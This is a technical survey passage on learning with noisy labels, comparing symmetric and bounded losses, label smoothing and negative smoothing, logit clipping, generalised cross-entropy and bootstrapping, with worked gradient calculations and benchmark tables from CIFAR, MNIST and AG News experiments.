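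They also prove an error bound for approximate one-hot outputs under symmetric noise. If the sum of losses over all labels stays within δ of its value for the fixed vector, the classifier that is best on noisy labels has a clean loss at most 2*c*δ above the minimum, where

*c* = η/((1 − η)K − 1)

With ten classes, *c* is 0.08 at 40% noise and 0.8 at 80%, so the bound becomes ten times weaker.

The bound also requires δ to shrink as the outputs approach the fixed vector. This fails for plain cross-entropy near one-hot outputs, because the loss for a label grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero. Summed over the three possible labels, the loss rises from 10.6 for the prediction (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) to 19.8 for (0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005), which is closer to one-hot. The bound works for a fixed vector such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), or for a loss with an upper limit.

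In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, sparse regularisation raised accuracy on MNIST with 80% symmetric noise from 22.7% to 98.1%. They also found that the share of training images with a top probability above 0.99 stayed high with sparse regularisation and low with the plain losses. They take this as evidence that one-hot outputs bring noise tolerance, but the outputs were both highly confident and nearly equal in confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Training with a fixed but moderate level of confidence could separate them. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, using a smoothed vector instead of a one-hot vector.

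### Sharpening the output by formula

*ε-Softmax* makes outputs nearly one-hot without a penalty. It adds a number *m* to the largest probability and divides all of them by *m* + 1. With *m* = 9, the prediction (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) becomes (0.967, 0.025, 0.009). The distance to the nearest one-hot vector is at most √(1 − 1/K)/(*m* + 1), whatever the network computes. Even a uniform prediction over ten classes gets a top probability of 0.91. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this method and sparse regularisation as ways to relax the symmetric condition.

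The formula affects training differently from a confidence reward. When the label contradicts the network's top class, the gradient is the same as under plain cross-entropy. When they agree, the gradient is multiplied by *p*/(*p* + *m*), so the network almost stops learning from that label. The paper compares this to early stopping.

The theorem doesn't explain why training with the formula works. With two classes and *m* = 10,000, the loss drops from 9.9 to almost 0 when the labelled class overtakes the other. This drop makes the loss resemble the 0-1 loss, which is why its minimum tolerates noise. But gradient descent uses only the slope on either side of the drop, so the drop itself doesn't affect the updates.

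Sharpened cross-entropy alone fits clean data less well than ordinary cross-entropy, so the paper adds mean absolute error to the loss. In the plotted CIFAR-10 runs, the weights are 0.01 for the sharpened cross-entropy and 5 for mean absolute error. With these weights, at *p* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.01, the pull from mean absolute error is about ten times that from the sharpened cross-entropy, so these runs are weak evidence about the effect of sharpening.

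A test on CIFAR-100 is more informative because it varies only *m*:

| *m* | No noise | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 37.0% | 11.7% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 39.4% | 13.1% | 48.5% |
| 10,000 | 70.8% | 59.2% | 26.3% | 40.4% |
| 100,000 | 67.7% | 56.4% | 22.1% | 7.6% |

At *m* = 100, every output has a top probability of at least 0.99, yet accuracy under symmetric noise rose by only about two points. Accuracy rose much more at *m* = 10,000, where confidence could hardly increase further but the gradient from labels that agree with the prediction was about a hundred times smaller. This suggests that the change in the gradient matters more than the fixed confidence. The best value of *m* also depends on the type of noise, and the largest *m* severely reduced accuracy under asymmetric noise.

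### Later losses that are nearly symmetric

More recent work has returned to changing the loss. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a loss is from symmetric by its variation ratio, which is the steepest slope of the loss divided by the shallowest as the label's probability goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1 for mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy.

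They prove that a loss tolerates noise if its ratio is no larger than the probability of a correct label divided by that of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the limit is 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. One of their losses, −ln(*p* + *a*), has a ratio of (1 + *a*)/*a*, so it meets this condition when *a* = 1, which gives a ratio of 2.

The constant *a* also determines how confident the best prediction is. With three classes and 30% symmetric noise, the limit is 4.67. For a clear picture of a cat, the best prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 at *a* = 0 (plain cross-entropy), 0.81 at *a* = 0.1 and 1 at *a* = 1. A loss that meets the condition therefore leads to full confidence without an added reward for confidence.

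Adding the constant alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise from 19.0% to 63.8%. Wang and colleagues usually combine this loss with normalised cross-entropy, which divides an example's cross-entropy by its sum over all labels. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes such normalisation as a general way to make positive losses symmetric. The table compares the combination with the two earlier methods. The papers used similar training set-ups, and their results for cross-entropy agree to within two points. The papers are not independent tests, though, because Xiong Zhou co-wrote all three.

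| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.3% | 19.6% | 74.7% | 39.9% |
| Cross-entropy with sparse regularisation | 84.9% | 51.1% | 79.3% | 60.7% |
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | 85.9% | 59.0% | 78.9% | 59.2% |
| Variation-bounded and normalised cross-entropy | 87.7% | 64.5% | 79.2% | 64.8% |

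The gains are much smaller under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and they also depend on when researchers measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues measure it after the last epoch, when cross-entropy has already overfitted. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, their combination beat cross-entropy by 19 points (81.3% against 62.0%). *ε-Softmax* reports results from the best epoch on the same labels, though with different training settings, and its method beat cross-entropy by only 6 points (83.7% against 77.7%). Much of the advantage thus comes from avoiding a late decline in accuracy, which early stopping can also prevent.

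*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making any loss symmetric. It also proves that the unhinged loss, which is linear in the logits, is the only non-trivial symmetric loss that is convex, treats all classes alike, and never rises with the label's score. When labels are equally common, averaged peer loss is the average logit minus the label's logit, which meets the same requirements. It is therefore the unhinged loss, up to scale and an added constant, so the theories of peer loss and symmetric losses both cover the case β = 1.

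### Noise tolerance is not resistance to overfitting

All these theorems compare expected losses over unlimited data. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, object that plain cross-entropy also picks the right class in that setting. The noisy posterior ranks the classes in the same order as the clean one, even for unclear images. If a blurred image has clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, 30% symmetric noise changes them to 0.425, 0.315 and 0.26.

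Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They prove that networks whose probability estimates converge to the correct values as the amount of data grows need no special protection against symmetric noise below a rate of (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes.

Symmetric losses still have one theoretical advantage, which is that their guarantee holds for any family of classifiers, including simple ones that can't represent the noisy probabilities. Cross-entropy can fail with these simple classifiers, as in the choice between a confident correct answer and a low-confidence wrong one. This advantage matters less for large neural networks, which are flexible enough to learn the noisy probabilities.

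Neither kind of loss guarantees calibration. A network trained with cross-entropy learns the noisy probabilities, so it is underconfident on clean labels. Mean absolute error makes the network give all the probability to the most common label, so for the blurred picture it has a confidence of 1 in a class that is right only half the time. A network restricted to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is calibrated only if it is right 80% of the time.

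Olmin and Lindsten's other objection concerns finite training sets. Suppose all outputs are reorderings of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), every training image is different and 30% of the labels are wrong. A network that predicts the true class everywhere has an average training loss of 0.85, while one that has memorised every given label has a loss of 0.22. Memorising the labels therefore still lowers the training loss when confidence is fixed. The same is true of mean absolute error, where the two losses are 0.6 and 0.

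Ghosh and colleagues have a theorem for finite data, but it requires the number of examples to be large compared with the VC dimension, a measure of how many arbitrary labellings a family of classifiers can fit. The theorem is therefore unlikely to help with networks that can fit random labels on a whole training set. The earlier two-class paper, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), proves its results only for expected losses and comments briefly on finite samples.

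Olmin and Lindsten trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST with 30% and 50% symmetric label noise. With cross-entropy, the network fitted nearly all the training labels within 500 epochs, and test accuracy fell. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high for 5,000 epochs. But when they started training with mean absolute error from the weights that had overfitted with cross-entropy, the network also overfitted, and its training loss was lower than in the runs from random weights.

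The runs that looked robust had therefore not reached the lowest training loss. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that they were stuck in local minima, whereas the theory of symmetric losses concerns global minima. The gap calculation suggests how this happens. Under mean absolute error, the gradient from a wrong label vanishes as the label's predicted probability approaches zero, so a network that confidently predicts the true class hardly changes. The gradient also vanishes once a network has memorised the wrong label, because the true class then has almost no probability. Where training ends therefore depends on the starting weights, much as it does with a strong confidence regulariser.

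Later papers answer the objection only indirectly. Wang and colleagues still prove tolerance for expected losses and don't discuss the experiment. They argue that losses intermediate between cross-entropy and mean absolute error overfit because their gradient stays very steep where the label's probability is close to zero, as it is for most mislabelled examples. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with two well-known robust losses learn quickly at first, but their accuracy later levels off or falls in several noisy settings.

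## Smoothing labels, sharpening them, or capping confidence

Methods that lower a network's confidence can protect it from wrong labels about as well as the confidence regulariser does. Label smoothing trains the network to make less certain predictions, and logit clipping keeps its confidence below 100%. Both improve accuracy on noisy data, so a network doesn't need high confidence to resist label noise.

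### Label smoothing under noise

Label smoothing mixes each given label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With K classes and a smoothing rate r, the given class gets a target probability of 1 − r + r/K and every other class gets r/K. For three classes and r = 0.3, the label "cat" becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts these probabilities, so a network that fits every label perfectly has a confidence of 0.8.

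Label smoothing looks counterproductive on noisy data, because symmetric noise already spreads the average label over the wrong classes and smoothing spreads it further. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, also show that smoothing works in the opposite direction to backward correction, a method that cancels the noise on average if researchers know the noise rate. Smoothing penalises confidence by adding a multiple of the average loss over all classes, whereas backward correction subtracts a multiple of that average.

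They found that smoothing helps anyway. With 20% symmetric noise and r = 0.1, it raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. On ImageNet, the best rate they tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

When classes are equally common, backward correction is the same as the confidence regulariser with β set to the share of labels that the correction assumes to be random. In this set-up, a small reward for confidence (β = 0.1) reduced accuracy to 77.2% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100, while a small penalty improved it. Much larger values of β beat plain cross-entropy.

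Lukasik and colleagues also measured memorisation directly, on the CIFAR-100 training images:

| Smoothing rate | Correctly labelled images predicted as their true class | Mislabelled images predicted as their true class | Mislabelled images predicted as their given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

Label smoothing at 0.2 cut the memorised share by more than half. It lowered the network's confidence mostly in the wrong given labels, whereas backward correction raised confidence in both the true labels and the wrong ones.

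Their explanation is that smoothing shrinks the weights. For a linear classifier trained with squared error on centred data, a smoothing rate of r multiplies every weight by 1 − r. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, they prove that the term smoothing adds is smallest when all weights are zero. In a test on two clouds of points, mislabelling 5% of one class moved the boundary towards that class. Smoothing moved it back, and so did an ordinary penalty on large weights.

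The explanation is incomplete. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and the squared-error case can't explain better accuracy, because multiplying all weights by the same number doesn't change the top class. Liu remarked in 2021 that there was little theory beyond the idea that smoothing is "conservative". *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal amount of smoothing for noisy labels, but leaves open whether smoothing can help when the labels are clean.

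The gap calculation doesn't explain the benefit either. Under smoothing, a contradicting label closes the gap to the top class at a rate of 1 − r + (p − q). For p = 0.97, q = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the rate is 1.76, compared with 1.96 without smoothing.

A better candidate is how much memorising a label lowers the loss. Take ten classes and a network that gives the true class of a mislabelled image a probability of 0.999. Under plain cross-entropy, switching to the wrong label with equal certainty lowers the loss on that image by about 9. With label smoothing at r = 0.2, the best prediction gives 0.82 to one class and 0.02 to each of the others, and switching the favoured class from the true one to the wrong label lowers the loss by only 3.0. At r = 0.8, the reduction is 0.25. Weight decay penalises the extra weight a network needs to single out individual images, so the network should memorise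 fewer of them when the reduction in loss is smaller.

### Negative label smoothing

Wei and colleagues allow negative smoothing rates, which raise the target for the given class above 1 and make the other targets negative. The network's outputs are still ordinary probabilities.

The best rate follows from the fact that symmetric noise and smoothing do the same thing to the average label. With two classes and noise rate e, noise multiplies the difference between the label's two entries by 1 − 2e, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − r. If r* is the rate that works best on clean labels, the two factors together should equal 1 − r*, which gives

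r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

For e = 0.3 and r* = 0, the rate is −0.6/0.4 = −1.5. The label (1, 0) becomes (1.75, −0.75), and the label (0, 1) becomes (−0.75, 1.75). An image of the first class has the first label 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so its average label is

0.7 × (1.75, −0.75) + 0.3 × (−0.75, 1.75) = (1, 0)

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the average loss equals the loss on clean labels. Backward correction uses the same two vectors at this noise rate.

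The formula also allows positive rates. If the best rate on clean labels is 0.4, it falls to 0.25 at 10% noise, zero at 20% and −0.5 at 30%. Noise up to 20% therefore supplies some or all of the smoothing that the network would have needed on clean labels.

With equally common classes, dividing the smoothed loss by 1 − r gives the loss with the confidence regulariser, where

β = −r/(1 − r)

A rate of −1.5 corresponds to β = 0.6, the value that made the loss on the wrong label cancel in the earlier two-class example, and a rate of −6 corresponds to β = 0.86. β stays below 1 for any negative rate, so a contradicting label still pulls harder on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one. Wei and colleagues prove that peer loss, where β = 1, is the limit as the rate goes to minus infinity.

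The formula predicted the best rates well on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. With K classes and symmetric noise at rate ε, the formula becomes ((K − 1)r* − Kε)/((K − 1) − Kε). Here r* was 0. The table shows accuracy.

| Smoothing rate | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 86.3% | 85.6% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 79.8% |
| 0 | 88.2% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
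| Formula (0, −0.15, −0.36, −0.67, −1.14) | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| −1.14 | 72.4% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

At 40% noise, the formula's rate recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that plain cross-entropy had lost. A rate that was too negative greatly reduced accuracy, and positive smoothing did worse than no smoothing at every noise level.

### Positive and negative rates on images

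The CIFAR-10 results are less orderly. In the asymmetric setting, each wrong label is the next class on the list.

| Smoothing rate | No noise | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 20% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92.91% | 88.88% | 81.48% | 73.16% | 90.45% |
| 0.4 | 93.05% | 87.13% | 81.50% | 74.21% | 90.49% |
| 0 | 91.44% | 85.08% | 80.42% | 75.34% | 88.32% |
| −0.4 | 93.55% | 87.55% | 81.58% | 75.95% | 87.27% |
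| −6 | 93.14% | 88.94% | 84.52% | 77.42% | 89.70% |

At 20% symmetric noise, strong smoothing and strong negative smoothing each added almost four points. At 60%, smoothing at a rate of 0.8 lost 2.2 points, while a rate of −6 gained 2.1. For r* = 0 and ten classes, the formula gives rates of −0.29, −0.8 and −2 at the three noise levels, but −6 did best at all of them. Correcting the average label can't fully explain the gain, especially since most nonzero rates also helped without noise.

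Positive smoothing performed best under asymmetric noise. Negative smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, so it can't cancel errors that all fall on one class. At r = −6, the average target is 5.0 for the true class, 0.8 for the next class and −0.6 for each of the other eight. The loss drives those eight probabilities to zero and leaves the true class with a probability of 5.0/5.8, or 0.86, compared with 0.80 under plain cross-entropy.

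Negative smoothing also needs a warm-up period of training with plain cross-entropy. Under 20% asymmetric noise, a rate of −0.4 gave 19.71% accuracy without a warm-up and 89.60% with one. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the same rate gave 40.30% without a warm-up and 56.97% with one. Wei and colleagues explain that without a warm-up, the network becomes overconfident too early and settles in a poor solution. Positive rates worked with or without a warm-up, and the noisy results in the table use whichever did better.

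Part of the gain from setting r = −6 instead of r = 0 may come from larger training steps. After 120 epochs of warm-up, Wei and colleagues trained for another 100 at a learning rate of one millionth, a thousandth of its value at the end of the warm-up. A smoothing rate of −6 puts a weight of 6.4 on the given label, so the network takes much larger steps than it does at r = 0. At 60% noise, two versions of peer loss that are equivalent in theory scored 79.6% and 76.7%, a larger difference than the one between r = −6 and r = 0. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to different training settings.

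The paper also reports that lower rates made correct predictions on test images more confident and wrong ones less confident. However, its measure mixes confidence with correctness. A low score on an error means the network has ruled out the right answer, so it isn't evidence of caution.

With human labelling errors, whether the smoothing rate was positive or negative made little difference on two of three datasets. At the best rate for each method, positive smoothing scored 82.8% and negative smoothing 83.0% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, and they scored 73.4% and 74.2% on Clothing1M. On CIFAR-100N, negative smoothing scored 58.6% and positive smoothing 55.8%. Cross-entropy scored 77.7% on CIFAR-10N, 68.9% on Clothing1M and 55.5% on CIFAR-100N, but those figures come from a public leaderboard and are not the best of several settings.

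### Penalties on confident outputs and blended images

A more direct way to lower confidence is to subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which is entropy minimisation with the sign reversed. DivideMix uses this confidence penalty during its warm-up under asymmetric noise, so that the network doesn't fit the wrong labels with near-certainty before the method sorts examples by loss.

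For a single mislabelled example, the penalty initially adds to the wrong label's pull on the prediction. With two classes and a weight of 1, the pull on a prediction of 0.95 rises from 1.90 to 2.18, because the penalty also pushes the prediction towards an even split. Once the wrong label becomes the top class, the penalty opposes the label's pull, and the label's probability levels off at 0.78. The network still memorises the label, but its loss on the example stays clearly above zero.

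Mixup lowers the target's confidence by blending two images and their labels in the same proportions. If a cat mislabelled "horse" makes up 60% of a blend with a correctly labelled dog, the target is 0.6 for "horse" and 0.4 for "dog". The gradient is the prediction minus this target, so the wrong label contributes 60% as much to it as usual. The partner image and the proportions change from one pass to the next, so it is harder for the network to learn a fixed answer for one image. DivideMix combines mixup with two networks and corrected labels, so the contribution of each technique can't be determined from its high scores alone.

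*An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (Shoham, Avidor and Israel, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why penalties on the outputs help. A strong penalty keeps all logits close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost linear in the logits and behaves like the unhinged loss, which is robust to symmetric noise.

The confidence regulariser turns cross-entropy into the same loss at β = 1. In theory, then, a heavy penalty on confidence and a moderate reward for it lead to the same loss. In both cases, a contradicting label closes the gap at a rate of about 1. Under the penalty, this is because every prediction is nearly uniform.

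With a quadratic penalty on the logits, symmetric label noise shrinks the best logits without changing their direction, so the classes stay in the same order. For three classes, the best logits for a clear picture of a cat are proportional to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) with clean labels and (0.37, −0.18, −0.18) with 30% symmetric noise. Shoham and colleagues analyze entropy penalties and label smoothing only approximately, and they report no experiments. Their result, like the others on symmetric losses, covers only expected losses.

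### Logit clipping

Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, limit confidence directly. (The first author is not the Wei of the smoothing paper.) If an image's logit vector is longer than a threshold, they scale it down to the threshold before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes but caps the top probability. With ten classes, the cap is 0.48 for a threshold of 2 and 0.96 for a threshold of 5.

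Clipping also changes the gradient. Once a logit vector is long enough to be clipped, lengthening it further doesn't change the loss, so only changes in its direction matter. Suppose the ten logits sum to zero, the nine losing ones are equal, and clipping rescales the vector to length 2. A label that agrees with the top class then produces no gradient. A contradicting label closes the gap between the unclipped logits of the top class and the labelled class at a rate of 0.89 if the unclipped vector has length 2, and 0.18 if it has length 10. Under plain cross-entropy, the rate would approach 2 as confidence grew.

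Wei, Zhuang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the clean loss of the classifier with the lowest clipped loss on noisy labels can be from the minimum. For K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the bound is ηK/((1 − η)K − 1) times the gap between the highest and lowest possible loss. The losses of any two classifiers differ by at most that gap, so the bound is uninformative once the factor reaches 1, which happens at 45% noise with ten classes.

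Their experiments include the most direct comparison of raising and capping confidence. They trained a 40-layer WideResNet with cross-entropy, with the confidence regulariser, with clipping, and with the regulariser and clipping together. They apparently used the regulariser without the sample sieve, since the comparison covers loss functions. The figures are averages over the last ten epochs of five runs, and the asymmetric and instance-dependent noise rates are 40%.

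| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, asymmetric | CIFAR-100, instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.88% | 68.26% | 47.07% | 47.68% | 52.49% |
| Confidence regulariser | 85.32% | 86.65% | 55.37% | 50.24% | 59.85% |
| Clipping | 84.37% | 86.74% | 63.16% | 59.04% | 66.24% |
| Both | 86.06% | 87.75% | 62.67% | 63.32% | 66.31% |

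Clipping roughly matched the regulariser on CIFAR-10 and beat it by six to nine points in these CIFAR-100 settings. With 100 classes, all but one of the clipping lengths tested keep confidence below 0.61, so a network that could never be confident resisted the noise better than one trained to be confident. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N, clipping reached 82.06% and the regulariser 82.28%.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Wei, Zhuang and colleagues used noisy held-out labels to choose the length separately for each setting from eleven values, and a different β might have helped the regulariser on CIFAR-100. Early stopping would also shrink the lead over cross-entropy. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that confidence itself protects against label noise.

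Forcing every image's logits to the same length worked less well than clipping only the longer ones. Under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the fixed length reached 81.81% accuracy and clipping reached 86.91%. This is some evidence against the theory of fixed confidence, although fixing the length doesn't fix the top probability exactly.

### Generalised cross-entropy

A loss can be bounded without capping confidence. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss (1 − qᵃ)/a, where q is the probability of the given label and a lies between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as a goes to zero and equals mean absolute error, up to scale, at a = 1. The loss never exceeds 1/a, which is about 1.43 at their usual setting of a = 0.7.

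The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by qᵃ. With a top probability of 0.97 and q = 0.01, a contradicting label closes the gap at a rate of 0.08 instead of 1.96. For a uniform prediction, the rate is 0.20 with ten classes and 0.04 with a hundred, so learning starts slowly on datasets with many classes.

Generalised cross-entropy, a bounded loss, raises confidence when a network learns the noise rate. The prediction that minimises the expected loss is proportional to the noisy posterior raised to the power 1/(1 − a). With three classes, 30% symmetric noise and a = 0.7, the noisy posterior (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) becomes about (0.988, 0.006, 0.006). The loss therefore reduces the influence of wrong labels and also sharpens the average target.

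Zhang and Sabuncu tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. The asymmetric noise changes labels in only five of the ten classes, for example by labeling trucks as cars.

| Loss | 20% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 20% asymmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0% | 74.1% | 53.8% | 88.6% | 80.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.8% | 82.5% | 64.1% | 89.3% | 76.7% |
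| Truncated version | 89.7% | 82.7% | 67.9% | 89.5% | 82.3% |

At 40% asymmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy did worse than plain cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network became confident in wrong labels because the noise only mixed up similar classes. A loss that gives more weight to labels the network already predicts confidently would then reinforce the mistake. The truncated version, which leaves out examples whose label has a predicted probability below 0.5, avoided this problem.

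The slow start can make training fail. In experiments by Wei, Zhuang and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy reached only 9.1% accuracy. Adding logit clipping raised this to 62.1%, presumably because clipping keeps the probability of the given label from falling close to zero, where the gradient vanishes.

A 2026 variant avoids the slow start. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, replace the softmax with a function matched to the loss, which makes the loss convex in the logits. A contradicting label then has a full-strength pull on a uniform prediction. They compared the losses under symmetric noise over five runs, choosing the setting of each loss and the best epoch on noisy held-out labels:

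| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 77.3% | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.0% | 83.8% | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| Minimax version | 86.9% | 83.5% | 58.9% | 52.7% |

At the start of training, a mislabelled example has very different effects under the two generalised losses, yet both led to almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their effects are more alike once predictions are confident. For example, suppose there are ten classes, with predicted probabilities of 0.97 for one, 0.01 for another and 0.0025 for each of the other eight. A contradicting label then pulls about twice as hard as an agreeing one under the original loss and 1.7 times as hard under the minimax version, compared with 49 times as hard under plain cross-entropy.

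### Why opposite methods can both work

The noise rate partly explains why findings on label smoothing conflict. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) contrasts the benefit that Lukasik and colleagues found with evidence that smoothing blurs the estimated probabilities too much at high noise levels. On Splice, a small two-class dataset of DNA sequences, a smoothing rate of 0.8 gave 98.0% accuracy without noise, 94.6% at 10% noise and 76.0% at 40%, while a rate of −8 gave 94.3%, 94.6% and 84.5%. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, smoothing at 0.8 leaves an average target of 0.16 for the true class and 0.09 for each other class, so the model has little difference to learn from.

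Low confidence can still help when the noise rate is high. Clipping added 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100 at 50% symmetric noise. It limits the network's output without changing the labels, so the target keeps the full difference between the true class and the others.

The stage of training matters mainly for methods that raise confidence. Rewarding confidence early can lock in mistakes, which is consistent with negative smoothing collapsing without a warm-up. Keeping confidence low early and raising it later would be a sensible schedule, but clipping also worked with a cap on confidence throughout training.

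The most useful distinction is between a method's effect on the average target and its effect on single examples. The table shows how strongly one label affects a prediction that gives the top class a probability of 0.97 and another class 0.01.

| Method | Contradicting label narrows the gap by | Agreeing label widens the gap by |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing, r = 0.2 | 1.76 | −0.16 |
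| Negative smoothing, r = −6 (loss divided by 7) | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, a = 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Confidence regulariser, β = 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Negative smoothing, like the regulariser, keeps correct labels influencing training after the network has fitted them. Generalised cross-entropy also shifts the balance towards correct labels, but does so by reducing the influence of wrong ones.

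Label smoothing doesn't fit this pattern, because even a label that agrees with a very confident prediction makes it less confident. Label smoothing more plausibly protects the network by limiting how much it can lower the loss by memorising a label. Clipping also limits this gain. With ten classes and the logit vector clipped to a length of 2, switching the prediction from the true class to a wrong label can lower the loss by at most 2.1. The confidence regulariser doesn't limit the gain, but it slows the network's progress towards it.

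Both routes can reduce memorisation, though they push confidence in opposite directions. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments measured the memorised share for smoothing, clipping and the regulariser in the same set-up. The combined runs suggest that the two kinds of protection overlap, since adding the regulariser to clipping changed accuracy by about one point or less in most CIFAR-100 settings. The exception was a gain of 4.3 points under asymmetric noise.

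The choice between the two routes affects calibration more clearly. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Lukasik and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.1 points with plain cross-entropy, 10.8 with smoothing at 0.1 and 21.4 with backward correction at 0.1. Smoothing at 0.2 increased the gap to 15.6, so lowering confidence too far can also harm calibration. Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration across all classes. On CIFAR-100, plain cross-entropy's calibration error fell from 22.2% with clean labels to 6.1% with 40% noise. Generalised cross-entropy was nine points more accurate at that noise level, but its calibration error was 37.2%.

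## Using the model's own predictions as training targets

Early in training, a network often predicts the true class of an image whose label is wrong. Several methods exploit this by replacing part of each given label with the network's own prediction. This usually raises the network's confidence, but that explains only part of the benefit. The most successful of these methods, early-learning regularisation, also keeps a record of the network's earlier predictions.

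### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation began as a way to learn from unlabelled data. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, considered training sets in which only a few examples have labels. Cross-entropy loss requires labels, so they added a loss term for each unlabelled example, equal to the entropy of the model's prediction times a weight λ.

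The added term is based on the assumption that regions with little data separate the classes. If a classifier's predictions change smoothly, they are evenly split at the boundary between two classes. An unlabelled example there has an entropy of 0.69, while one with a top probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. Lowering the total entropy therefore moves the boundary away from the examples and into a gap between clusters, if there is one.

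The argument fails for a classifier that can switch abruptly from one fully confident prediction to another, because it can then put the boundary anywhere between examples without being penalised. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore also penalised large weights. Large neural networks are flexible enough for this failure to be a concern.

The main test used two overlapping clusters of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 settings, a linear classifier trained only on the labelled points had an error rate of 14.9%. Adding the entropy term reduced this to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. Unlabelled points helped most when the clusters overlapped little.

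They also tried labels whose true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters. The term no longer helped, but it did no harm, because cross-validation chose a λ close to zero. This safeguard relies on correct labels in the held-out data, so it may work less well if those labels are noisy.

Self-training is an older method in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about and then trains on those labels. Grandvalet and Bengio treat it as the case λ = 1. They expected smaller values to limit the influence of the unlabelled data, and increasing λ slowly to help training avoid poor solutions.

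### Soft and hard bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, applied a similar idea to labeled examples, some with wrong labels. Their training target is a weighted average of the given label, with weight 1 − s, and the network's current prediction, with weight s. Soft bootstrapping uses the predicted probabilities, and hard bootstrapping uses only the most probable class.

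Suppose the cat picture from the first section has the wrong label, "horse", and the network predicts 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "horse". With s = 0.2, the soft target is (0.133, 0.049, 0.818) and the hard target is (0.2, 0, 0.8).

With yₖ as the entries of the label vector, the soft loss is

−Σ [(1 − s)yₖ + s pₖ] ln pₖ = −(1 − s) Σ yₖ ln pₖ − s Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The first term on the right is cross-entropy times 1 − s, and the second is the prediction's entropy times s. Dividing by 1 − s gives cross-entropy plus s/(1 − s) times the entropy, so soft bootstrapping is entropy minimisation on labelled examples.

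This only holds if the gradient also passes through the target. Some implementations treat the target as a constant, and the gradient with respect to the logits is then the prediction minus the target, which equals (1 − s)(pₖ − yₖ). The update is the same as for ordinary cross-entropy but with a smaller step, so it adds no reward for confidence.

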